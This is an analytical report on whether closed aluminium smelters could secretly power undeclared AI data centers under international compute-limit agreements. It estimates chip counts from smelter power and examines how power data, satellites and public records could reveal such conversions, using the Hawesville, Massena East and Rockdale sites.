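# Closing aluminium smelters and other heavy industry to power secret AI data centers

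## How a smelter's electricity compares with a data center's

Aluminium smelters are among the largest single users of electricity in the world. A smelter makes aluminium by passing a strong direct current through alumina, an oxide refined from bauxite ore, and one plant can draw as much power as several hundred thousand homes. AI data centers, which may hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, now draw power on the same scale. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing a state may devote to AI, though none is in force. Under such an agreement, a state could in principle close a smelter or a steelworks and give the electricity to an unreported data center, and the other parties would need a way to detect this.

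In October 2024 a podcast host asked Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, how long China would need to build the world's biggest AI data center. Patel thought outsiders would be unable to notice it, because a gigawatt is "a drop in the bucket" in a country with so much heavy industry. He believed that the world's largest aluminium mill is in China and uses "north of 5 gigawatts". If China stopped making aluminium there and ran AI instead, he said, "I don't know if we could tell", because it could build ten or so other mills to replace the lost metal. The host concluded that chip controls would then be the only way left to restrain Chinese AI.

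Dylan Patel was speaking off the cuff and gave no source for the 5 gigawatts, but his remark is specific enough to check. It assumes that a smelter uses enough power for a leading AI data center, that the power can be switched to one without much delay, and that the switch would leave little evidence for outsiders to find. Whether the last assumption holds for China depends on the size and records of the Chinese industry, but the first can be tested with simple arithmetic.

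### What an agreement would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI or ways to verify them. Four set numerical limits, mostly on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. Two would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the strictest above 10^24. Two of the four also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts commonly use to measure computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so these caps equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

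A party could break such a limit by running forbidden work at a declared site or by building a site in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) called secret sites "undeclared data centers" and proposed looking for them with national technical means, the arms control term for satellites and other methods that a state can use without the other side's consent. Proposals to use power data soon followed. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, five of the eight proposals include some monitoring of power consumption to find hidden capacity.

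Chips need electricity to compute, so a site's power use can help reveal a secret data center. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe two ways a state could get data on another's power use: obtaining grid records through espionage, or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Analysts would then estimate a site's computing from the energy it receives. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, but a secret data center using as much power as a smelter would be one.

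### What a smelter draws

Commercial smelters use the Hall-Héroult process, which dates from 1886. Workers feed alumina into a bath of molten fluoride salts at about 960 °C, in a carbon-lined steel cell called a pot. Current flows from carbon blocks hanging in the bath to the lining below and splits the alumina. Liquid aluminium sinks to the bottom, and the oxygen combines with the carbon blocks and leaves as carbon dioxide. The International Aluminium Institute, the producers' association, counts only metal from such pots as primary aluminium, which excludes recycled metal. Remelting scrap takes a small fraction of the electricity that smelting does.

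A pot needs only four to five volts but often several hundred thousand amperes. Engineers therefore wire hundreds of pots in series, so the same current passes through all of them. This row is called a potline, and operators start it or shut it down as one unit.

Smelting takes so much electricity because each aluminium atom needs three electrons, which works out at 2,980 ampere-hours per kilogram of metal. At 4.2 volts that is 12.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), but around 6% of the current does no useful work, so the real figure is nearer 13.3 kWh per kilogram, or 13.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne. Converting the grid's alternating current to direct current uses a little more, as do the fans and fume-cleaning equipment. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* reports one figure for the direct current alone and a higher one that includes these extras.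 Both leave out casting the metal and making the carbon blocks, so a smelter's total demand is somewhat higher than either figure.

The load is steady because the current that splits the alumina also keeps the bath molten. If it fails for more than a few hours the pots begin to freeze, and restarting a frozen potline is slow and expensive. Operators therefore run day and night at nearly constant power, and a smelter's output over a year is enough to estimate its draw at any moment:

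megawatts = tonnes per year × MWh per tonne ÷ 8,760

A smelter's average power draw is its annual output times the electricity it uses per tonne, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. A plant that makes 250,000 tonnes a year at 14.5 MWh per tonne, a reasonable figure for an older smelter including auxiliary equipment, uses 3.625 million MWh a year, or about 414 megawatts (MW) on average. An error of half a megawatt-hour per tonne would change the result by only 14 MW, so the estimate depends mainly on the tonnage, which companies and governments often publish.

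By the same formula, a smelter that draws 5 gigawatts, as in Dylan Patel's example, would make about 3 million tonnes a year. That is more than twice the 1.3 million tonnes that *The geography of green aluminium*, from the trade publication AlCircle, gives for the whole of Norway. AlCircle estimates that smelting worldwide uses up to 950 terawatt-hours a year, a continuous draw of about 108 gigawatts. A 414 MW plant draws less than half of one percent of that.

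### How many chips the same power runs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) each. At that rate, the smelter's 414 MW could run about 318,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder 1 kW, which would give 414,000. Both pairs cite Nvidia's data sheet for the same eight-chip server, which lists a maximum of 10.2 kW, or just under 1.3 kW per chip, so 1.3 kW is the better figure for machines at full load. Neither figure includes cooling and other building overheads. If those add a fifth, the smelter's power could run about 265,000 H100s.

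That is enough to break the proposed limits. Training at 40% of their rated speed, a level that Scher and Thiergart mention as an illustration, the chips would pass the strictest of the four limits within three hours and the loosest, 10^27 FLOP, in three to four months.

The comparison changes with newer chips. Nvidia's 2026 system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin processors. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, puts the rack's draw at roughly 190 to 230 kW or more. The smelter's 414 MW would run between 1,800 and 2,200 such racks, or 130,000 to 157,000 processors. The power ratings are still somewhat uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, citing an unofficial source, says Nvidia raised the power of the processor itself from 1.8 to 2.3 kW.

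Fewer processors can still do as much computing, because each one does far more work than an H100. Estimates of real sites account for this by converting mixed hardware into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and public documents, publishes each site's computing capacity and its "IT power", the electricity that goes to the computers alone. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists 199,000 on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The table applies these ratios to the example smelter, with no electricity set aside for cooling.

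| Hardware | Power per unit | Units that 414 MW runs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, server at full load | 1.3 kW | 318,000 |
| H100-equivalent, round figure | 1 kW | 414,000 |
| H100-equivalent, CoreWeave Chester | 0.93 kW | 444,000 |
| H100-equivalent, Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.19 kW | 347,000 |
| H100-equivalent, Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 947,000 |
| Rubin processor in an NVL72 rack | 2.6–3.2 kW | 130,000–157,000 |

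The Omaha projection is for one company's mix of chips and may not come true, but it fits the general trend. Scher and Thiergart cite computing per watt growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 2.6 over two years, and Epoch AI's figures for Omaha imply 2.7.

As computing takes less power, an agreement becomes harder to check, because it limits computing but power use is what outsiders can see. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes 130 MW, about a third of the example smelter's power. At the Omaha ratio for 2028, the same computing capacity would take about 44 MW, roughly a tenth. A state could then free enough power by cutting the smelter's output partially, as smelters do for ordinary commercial reasons, without closing it.

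### The 10-megawatt threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten say that data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

The argument is mainly about cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. At 10 MW the operator needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building could fit on 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. At 1 MW the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kW everything fits in a 12-metre container, with no external cooling that would stand out.

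The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one 2025 experiment by Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten report, using a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample evidently held nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

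The 10 MW figure is better read as the size at which an analyst who already has the right satellite image can recognise a data center, not the size at which a search of a whole country would find one. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, permits and existing databases, and turns to satellite images afterwards. It acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure for that kind of search, and that many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing.

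A data center that used all the power of the example smelter would be about forty times above the threshold. The evidence suggests that outsiders would recognise it if its owner did not try to hide it, though not by every usual sign. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the three features that identify an AI data center from above. A smelter already has a large substation, and big equipment would not look out of place beside its long halls. Cooling equipment is the best clue, because potrooms lose their heat mostly through roof vents, so rows of chillers or cooling towers would be new to the site.

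Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with deliberate concealment, nobody can rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents exist undetected, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They also derive a rough ceiling on hidden capacity from the number of chips rather than the power supply. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A state with a closed smelter would still have to obtain chips, and the 318,000 H100s that one smelter could power would be about a third of that remainder.

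### One steady load among many

A hidden data center still has to draw power, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power records would reveal it. A data center's draw is high, continuous and nearly flat through the day, which distinguishes it from offices and shops but not from other users that never switch off. They name smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants as examples. They also cite 137 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. Worldwide, there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers above 10 MW. A utility would see a new 10 MW load, but could not tell from its size alone that it was for AI.

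Even that requires the utility's help, which a state breaking an agreement would be unlikely to offer. Grid records also miss factories that own their power stations. Koopmanschap and Barten still see some use for power data as a second, independent check, because a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more electricity than its stated purpose requires.

Scher and Thiergart doubt the method for a different reason. They list power grid analysis among their mechanisms, but advise states to track chips rather than data centers. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly the load of 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips without any one of them standing out. If training across sites becomes practical, a state that wanted to cheat would have less need of a smelter's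 power supply, and watching smelters would detect only one way of cheating.

Most of the technical work on power measurement concerns sites that inspectors already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats confirming the absence of hidden data centers as a separate goal from checking what happens inside declared ones. It proposes power meters for declared sites. For hidden ones, it relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes metering furthest, with a method that detects the regular rise and fall in power use as a training run repeats its calculation. In simulations, using a meter that takes two readings a second, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with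 a 1% rate of false alarms. An inspector with such a meter on a smelter's supply might be able to tell training from electrolysis, but Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only against other AI work, and the inspector would first need a reason to suspect that smelter.

The swap that Dylan Patel described poses a further difficulty, which the literature on power monitoring has hardly addressed. A secret data center normally adds to a region's demand, so analysts who subtract every known user from the total supply would find electricity that they cannot explain. When a data center takes over a smelter's supply, one flat load of 414 MW replaces another and the total does not change. The analysts would find no unexplained electricity as long as they still listed the smelter as operating. However, the plant would have stopped taking in alumina and shipping out aluminium. Power data can therefore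 reveal this kind of violation only in combination with evidence of whether the smelter is still producing.

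## Hawesville, Kentucky: a smelter sold for an AI campus

A company is replacing an aluminium smelter in Hawesville, a small town on the Ohio River in Kentucky, with an AI data center that will use the same grid connection. The project is public and commercial, so it cannot show what a hidden conversion would look like, but its dates and figures show how much of a smelter a data center can reuse and how long the change takes.

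### Closure, failed restart and sale

The smelter ran from 1969 until its owner, Century Aluminum, idled it in the summer of 2022. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* attributes the closure to high electricity costs. In the local newspaper report *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans*, Boling (2026) quotes a county development official who put the loss at nearly 680 jobs. The county's revenue from its tax on wages fell by about 22%.

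County officials first asked Century whether it could restart all or part of the smelter, and in about April 2025 they offered to help it seek federal money. Century replied that business conditions did not justify reopening.

The smelter almost certainly did not restart after it closed in 2022, although a local radio station, WABX, reported that it had "restarted production last summer" (2025). Big Rivers (2026), the electricity cooperative that owns the transmission lines to the site, told the state regulator in April 2026 that the smelter had been closed since 2022. The cooperative expects a user of the full connection to pay a little over $10 million a year for transmission, and the buyer puts the revenue lost since the closure at about $40 million. That is about four years of payments, as would be expected if the plant had never restarted. The station may have confused Hawesville with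 Century's smelter at Mt. Holly, South Carolina, which the company was expanding.

On 2 February 2026 Century sold the site, about 750 acres (300 hectares), to a subsidiary of TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that was moving into AI data centers. Century received $200 million in cash and a 6.8% stake in the TeraWulf affiliate that will redevelop the land. Construction & Demolition Recycling, a trade magazine, and Boling both take these terms from Century's Form 8-K, the report that US-listed companies must file after a major event. TeraWulf (2026) announced the purchase in its own Form 8-K on the same day. Bitcoin miners had earlier moved onto two idle Alcoa smelter sites, Massena East in New York and Rockdale in Texas.

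The county had no part in the negotiations. Its elected head, Johnny Roberts, said officials learned who the buyer was only shortly before the sale. The land was already zoned for heavy industry, so the new owner did not need the county to rezone it.

### What TeraWulf bought

TeraWulf wanted the site for its power equipment. Finviz's *TeraWulf Shares Dart Higher On Strategic Infrastructure Acquisition* lists more than 250 buildable acres, high-voltage lines, a substation that was still energized, and a direct link to the regional transmission network. Five 161-kilovolt lines serve the site, with a combined limit of 482 MW under the new electricity contract. Big Rivers kept operating and maintaining that capacity for almost four years after the smelter stopped using it.

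The cash price is about a twentieth of the $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion that TeraWulf expects to spend on the buildings and site works. A new connection of the same size can take years. At Muskie, another campus it is developing in Kentucky, TeraWulf expects the second 500 MW of power in 2029, and the regulator has not yet approved it.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to lease the Hawesville campus for 20 years. CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic* gives its size as about 401 MW of "critical IT load", the power available to the computers. The other 81 MW of the connection is for cooling and electrical losses. It adds a fifth to the computing load, the same allowance used earlier for the example smelter. At 1.3 kW per chip, 401 MW would run about 308,000 H100s, three times the looser of the two cluster caps in published proposals.

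A month before the lease, TeraWulf had expected only about 370 MW of computing capacity from the same 482 MW. An analyst who knows the size of a site's connection can therefore estimate its computing capacity fairly well, but could easily be off by about 8% even with the owner's figures.

### A connection is not a supply

A grid connection lets a site draw power up to a certain limit, but someone still has to generate the electricity and sell it to the user. At Hawesville, the grid connection and the electricity supply had been separate for years before the smelter closed.

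Century once relied on Big Rivers for power, but left that arrangement and signed a new service agreement in August 2013. An affiliate of Century then bought electricity on the wholesale markets of MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. Kenergy, the local distribution cooperative, delivered the power to the smelter as its retail supplier. When Century idled the plant, its affiliate no longer needed that power. No power station was dedicated to the smelter, so the closure did not leave one idle. Generators across the region either sold the electricity to other customers or produced less.

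TeraWulf therefore had to arrange a new power supply. Under the contract it signed with Big Rivers and Kenergy on 20 March 2026, Big Rivers will buy the data center's electricity and capacity on the MISO markets and pass on the cost. Capacity is a commitment from generators to be available when demand peaks. None of the power will come from Big Rivers' own stations. The first term is 15 years, and for the first six TeraWulf must pay charges based on 482 MW even if it uses less.

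The right to use the transmission lines did not pass automatically with the land, so the contract could not take effect until Century had transferred its rights or Big Rivers had obtained others. MISO also had to approve the arrangements.

TeraWulf's chief strategy officer told the local newspaper that the campus was "not a new or incremental load on the local grid". The lines did carry a similar load until 2022, but the claim is misleading about generation, because the region has not had to supply the smelter since then and will have to find up to 482 MW again when the data center opens. Analysts with good regional data would see demand fall in 2022 and rise by a similar amount in 2027 and 2028. They would see no such gap if a data center replaced a smelter immediately. A buyer would also not need a new power supply if the smelter came with its own power station.

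The contract also shows how much an electricity supplier learns about its customer. Big Rivers owns the meters, and TeraWulf must send it an hourly demand forecast for each day and an estimate of peak demand for each season of the coming year. The 15-year term starts after TeraWulf declares construction complete or demand first exceeds 50 MW, so Big Rivers will have a dated record of the first large load. Its staff may enter the substation and inspect the metering equipment, but they have no right to enter the data center. The bills depend on average demand over half-hour periods, whereas the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested for detecting AI training needs two readings a second. A supplier with only billing data would know how much power the site used and when, but would have to rely on the customer to say what the power was used for.

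### What has to be built

Little of the smelter is useful to a data center. Its transformers and rectifiers fed direct current to the potlines, but a data center needs alternating current at much lower voltages, distributed to thousands of racks, with batteries and generators as backup. TeraWulf must therefore install new transformers and distribution equipment between the substation and the computers. It also needs high-capacity fibre links, which a smelter does not need.

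TeraWulf is demolishing the smelter, including its halls and tall stack, and cleaning up the contaminated ground. Three new data center buildings will stand on the smelter's footprint. Anthropic will pay for the servers, which TeraWulf expects to cost about $10 billion, more than twice as much as the buildings.

TeraWulf plans to cool the computers with a closed loop of fluid that carries heat to outdoor coolers, where large fans blow it into the air. The campus will have no evaporative cooling towers, so an analyst studying satellite images would have to recognise the banks of fans instead. Water records would be no more helpful for spotting the new activity, because TeraWulf says the data center will withdraw no water for its operations after the first fill, whereas the smelter used 550,000 gallons (about 2.1 million litres) a day.

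### The timetable

About three and a half years passed between the closure and the sale. Most of that time reflects Century's business decisions, so it is a poor guide to how fast a conversion can go. The conversion is better measured from February 2026, when TeraWulf took over and began preparing the site. The company now expects the first part of the campus to be ready in late 2027, about 20 to 23 months after the sale, and the rest by the second quarter of 2028. These dates are forecasts, and they have already slipped a little. In July the company still expected full capacity by early 2028.

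By November 2026 the project was a building site with a customer and an approved electricity contract. TeraWulf (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that on 4 November it had announced a definitive construction contract with the engineering firm Fluor for the three buildings. Google had agreed to provide credit support for the project's financing, which TeraWulf had yet to complete. The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026) confirms the contract and the late-2027 date, which left the site at least a year from running its first AI chips.

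A government in a hurry could skip some of these steps, but it might save little time. The regulator reviewed the electricity contract in just over four months, from 14 April to 21 August 2026, and TeraWulf continued demolition during the review. Most of the remaining time goes on clearing the site and building and equipping the halls, which any builder has to do. A builder with spare land could, however, put up the halls while the smelter was still running, so verifiers who want early warning would need to watch for construction at working smelters as well as closed ones.

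### The records the sale produced

Because no rezoning was necessary, the electricity contract gave residents their main formal opportunity to object. Tongate explains in *PSC to hold public hearing on TeraWulf data center power agreement* that the regulator was deciding only whether to approve the contract. But residents used the meeting to complain about the data center in general. WEKU (2026), a public radio station, reports that they raised concerns about electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water use.

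The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026), which regulates the state's utilities, publishes every filing in the case with its date. These documents, the securities filings and local reports form a long paper trail. The last column of the table is a judgement about a state with no free press and no listed companies. "Internal" means that officials would probably hold a similar document, but outsiders could see it only through inspection rights, espionage or a leak.

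| Date | Public record | Equivalent in a closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Century's closure announcement, and the layoff notice that US law requires | Internal |
| 2 February 2026 | Century's and TeraWulf's securities filings on the sale | None |
| From February 2026 | Press reports, including those by Boling and WABX | None, or official news only |
| 24 February | Public information meeting with about 200 residents | None |
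| 25 February and 12 March | Hiring event and meeting for local contractors | Internal recruitment and contracts |
| 13 March | Loan agreement, which TeraWulf reported in a securities filing | Internal, if the state lends the money |
| 20 March | Electricity contract, public from 14 April | Internal |
| 12 May | Regulator's order opening an investigation of the contract | None |
| 11 and 29 June | Big Rivers' answers to questions from the attorney general and the regulator's staff | Internal, if anyone asks |
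| 6 July | Announcement of the lease to Anthropic | None |
| 27 July | Regulator's public meeting, with an attendance list | None |
| 13 August | County head's letter in support of the project | None |
| 14 August | TeraWulf's energy plan for the state government, with the contract attached | Internal |
| By mid-August | Permits for stormwater, building on the floodplain and water withdrawal | Internal |
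| 18 August | Environmental studies, one with a file name dated 19 December 2025 | Internal, if the state requires them |
| 21 August | Regulator's final order | Internal |
| 4 and 6 November | Construction contract announcement and quarterly results | None |

Several of these documents give outsiders details that overhead images could not show. Big Rivers removed the fees from the public copy of the contract but left in the address, the 482 MW limit and the name of the company that owns the site. The attorney general's questions brought out the cost of the buildings and the expected computing capacity. Under an agreement on AI, inspectors could ask a state for the internal versions of such contracts for any site above a set size, though they would need some way to check that the list of sites was complete.

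Even in Kentucky, the parties kept the plan private until they were ready to announce it. The environmental study, dated December 2025, suggests work on the project began at least six weeks before the sale, but the study entered the public file only eight months later.

Other evidence does not depend on disclosure laws. Satellites could photograph the demolition of the smelter, the new halls and the outdoor coolers in any country. More than 600 smelter workers would know that the plant had closed, and at the peak of construction another 800 to 1,000 people would know what was replacing it. Many of them could speak to an inspector or a journalist, if they dared. Deliveries of alumina and shipments of metal would stop, as they did at the Mozal smelter in Mozambique. The electricity supplier would lose revenue, as Big Rivers did when it lost about $10 million a year in transmission fees, but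 in a closed state outsiders might never see its accounts.

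## Massena East and Rockdale: bitcoin miners in former Alcoa smelters

At Hawesville the buyer is demolishing the smelter to make room for AI halls, but bitcoin miners need much less from a site. They run specialised machines that guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new bitcoins. In 2018 a company called Coinmint installed such machines in the closed Massena East smelter, in the far north of New York State, and left much of the old plant standing. Other miners moved to a former smelter site at Rockdale, Texas. The machines can only mine bitcoin and cannot train AI models, but both sites have used a smelter's grid connection for computing.

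### Machines in the old halls

Alcoa, the largest US aluminium producer, began smelting at Massena in 1903 because dams on the St. Lawrence River offered cheap power. It closed the Massena East plant in 2014 because it could no longer compete with cheaper producers abroad. A Bloomberg reporter visited in November 2026, according to *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and saw weeds growing through the cracked tarmac and more than ten years of dust on most of the equipment in the huge main building. Yet bitcoin miners had used part of the plant since 2018, and Global Energy Monitor's *Massena Complex* describes the mine as the largest data center in the United States in its first year. An inspector judging the site by its condition could easily have thought it was abandoned.

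The conversion was fast. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, cites a June 2018 announcement that the mine had started operating. *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026), from Marcellus Drilling News, a trade site opposed to New York's energy policy, dates the arrival of Massena East's present buyer to 2017. If work began then, the first machines were running within 6 to 17 months. TeraWulf needs 20 to 23 months at Hawesville to finish just the first part of its campus. The comparison somewhat favours Massena East, because nobody has published how much power the mine drew when it opened.

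Mining machines are easy to house. Each is small and draws a few kilowatts, and the building only has to protect them and keep them cool enough. Operators often stack them in containers so that they can move them quickly. AI racks are much more demanding, since a single Vera Rubin rack draws as much power as sixty or seventy typical mining machines. The plan for the next stage at Massena suggests that old potline buildings are of little use at that density. *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (New York Almanack, 2026) describes a new data center of 1.5 million square feet (about 139,000 square metres), which would be easier to detect by satellite than the miners' arrival in 2018.

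### The 435 MW limit

Global Energy Monitor lists the mine's "power usage" as 435 MW, but according to its description, this is the most the substation can deliver. The actual load varies, so treating 435 MW as the mine's consumption would probably overstate it by a wide margin.

A rough check is to compare the number of machines needed to use 435 MW with the number in the largest known mines. *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, gives the power draw of several models. The site would need about 133,000 machines of a common recent type that draws about 3.3 kW, or 317,000 of an older model that draws 1.4 kW. The largest known mines had about 100,000 machines, according to *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration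 (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. Of the listed models, only the most powerful, at 5.3 kW, would fill the connection with fewer than 100,000 machines.

The smelter itself may not have used the full 435 MW either. Its closure removed 84,000 tonnes of annual capacity, which would take about 139 MW at 14.5 MWh per tonne, the figure used earlier for an older plant. That is less than a third of the substation's limit. The plant may have been larger in earlier decades, or the miners may have added equipment. Estimates of how much computing a site could support can therefore be far too low if they are based on the tonnage lost in its closure. With a fifth added to the computing load for cooling and losses, the site could run about 279,000 H100s at 435 MW, or about 89,000 at 139 MW. The smaller number would be under the looser of the two proposed cluster caps.

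### Did the cheap hydropower pass to the miners?

Public evidence does not establish whether Massena East has a secured supply of hydropower. The Energy Mag's *Alcoa Nears Sale of Idled Smelter to NYDIG* reports that the site has access to hydropower from the New York Power Authority, the state's public electricity producer. Global Energy Monitor could not establish whether Coinmint has a contract with the local hydroelectric generators. Both may be right, because a power connection does not guarantee a supply, as Hawesville showed.

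The Congressional Research Service adds that mining companies first approached the authority for power from its St. Lawrence dam in 2017, but this doesn't show whether they received any. In 2018, the year Coinmint started up, the state's utility regulator allowed municipal power authorities to set a separate tariff for customers with very dense loads, such as miners, to stop them from raising other customers' bills. An automatic transfer of the smelter's discount to a mine seems unlikely, because the discount is valuable to a public authority for the hundreds of jobs it protects, and a mine employs far fewer people.

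How the new user got its power matters to inspectors because a subsidised supply contract names its customer. If the state had to approve a new contract holder, the change would show when the site was converted. If the new user bought power on the open market, inspectors would need other evidence of the date.

### An agreement to sell

Alcoa kept the land while the miners used it. In April 2026 its chief executive, Bill Oplinger, said the company was close to selling Massena East to NYDIG, a bitcoin company, and that the deal "should be done in the middle part of this year" (Bloomberg, *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site*, 2026). In September Alcoa was still "very close" to a deal. In October it announced an agreement to sell part of the site to a data center company for up to $315 million.

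The sale had not closed by late November 2026. Alcoa has not named the buyer, but it is almost certainly NYDIG. Marcellus Drilling News reports that the buyer plans to reach 635 MW, and 凤凰网 reports that NYDIG plans to do the same by adding 200 MW to the existing 435 MW.

According to Asianet Newsable's *AA Stock Rises Overnight*, Oplinger told investors that Alcoa expects $50 million to $65 million at closing. Closing should come within about six months of the October call, subject to permits. Alcoa expects the rest by the end of 2030, though the agreement allows up to seven years to commission the data center.

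Permits are the main obstacle. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW for one year. The pause would still be in force in April 2027, when the six months run out. Marcellus Drilling News claims that the state has made the land illegal to develop, which overstates the effect of a one-year pause on a project with seven years to run. The town board, however, rejected its own six-month moratorium, according to North Country Now's *Massena town board split on future of data centers in North Country*, and New York Almanack reports a 3–2 vote that cleared the way for the data center. A resident has since threatened to sue the town if it goes ahead.

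All this produced a public record comparable to the one at Hawesville, but eight years after the computing began. Alcoa kept the land when the mine opened, so there was no sale to report. Anyone relying on property transfers to find converted smelters would have missed Massena East from 2018 to 2026.

### Rockdale and the Texas grid

Two companies mine bitcoin on the former smelter site at Rockdale. According to EIA, they estimate that each mine may need up to 500 MW. This is a maximum, like the 435 MW at Massena East. At their maximum, the two Rockdale mines together would need more than twice as much power as the 414 MW example smelter.

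Miners could buy electricity from the Texas grid through connections built for heavy industry, so neither mine depended on a power station belonging to the smelter. These connections were the site's main attraction, as they were at Hawesville. Electricity is a miner's main operating cost, so a low average price matters more than who generates the power.

Texas offered miners a further advantage because its grid operator, ERCOT, pays large customers to cut demand when power is scarce. EIA reports that ERCOT's program for large flexible loads had enlisted up to 1,530 MW, with miners among the main participants. A miner can switch off its machines at short notice and lose only the bitcoins it would have earned, and it can sometimes resell its electricity at a higher price. A smelter has much less freedom to cut power because its pots would freeze.

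This gives analysts a way to tell a mine from a smelter, even though Koopmanschap and Barten group the two as steady loads. Hourly demand at a mine in Texas should fall when prices spike, while a smelter's should stay nearly flat apart from brief cuts. If a declared mine stopped responding to prices, an inspector could reasonably ask whether its owner had replaced the mining machines with something more valuable. The test needs hourly data from the site's meter, and an AI company that accepted payments to cut its demand could unintentionally defeat it.

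ERCOT's flexible load program also requires owners to forecast their demand for the next five years, and since 2022 ERCOT has reviewed new connections above 75 MW. A list of these requests shows outsiders where large loads may appear, but many of the projects may never be built. By December 2025 ERCOT was tracking about 226 GW of requests, roughly half the average demand of the United States. Data centers accounted for about 73% of this and cryptocurrency mines for about 9%.

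### Alcoa's ten sites

Alcoa wants to repeat the Massena sale elsewhere. In February 2026 Oplinger told an investor conference that the company had ten closed or idle sites it hoped to sell to data center companies. TradingPedia's *Alcoa Targets Data Center Buyers for Portfolio of Idle Sites* (2026) reports that he expected the first sale by the end of June, with two more soon after. Bloomberg describes all ten as former US smelter sites.

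By late November, nine months had gone by without a completed sale, even though demand for sites was high and Alcoa was willing to sell. The company had announced only the Massena East agreement, and that sale had not yet closed. Alcoa now expects to raise $500 million to $1 billion by 2030 from asset sales and similar deals.

Alcoa expects to find buyers because data centers can afford power prices that cause many smelters to close. 凤凰网 cites an estimate by SAFE, a US energy policy group, that a new American smelter needs electricity at about $40 per MWh for decades to compete, while a data center can still operate profitably at about $115. For the example smelter, which uses 3.625 million MWh a year, the difference is about $272 million a year.

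In a market economy, closing a smelter and building a data center on its land is an ordinary business decision. The United States has lost most of the roughly 30 primary smelters it had in 1980, so it has many old grid connections that could be reused this way. A closure alone would therefore be weak evidence of a violation, and inspectors would learn more by checking whether the new user had declared its computing capacity.

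### How EIA found 137 mines

The mines at Massena and Rockdale were among the largest new electricity users in the country, but EIA had no routine statistics that could identify them. In early 2024 it published a count of US cryptocurrency mines, compiled mainly from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and internet searches. It also used letters from mining companies to members of Congress, who had asked in August 2022 about the companies' electricity use.

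The search found 137 mines. EIA knew the maximum power draw of 101 of them, which totals 10,275 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give this figure for all 137 mines, but it covers only about three quarters of them. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines, in 21 states. If the 36 mines without a power figure were of average size, they would add about 3,700 MW. They are probably smaller, since large mines and listed companies attract more reporting, but EIA could not check this.

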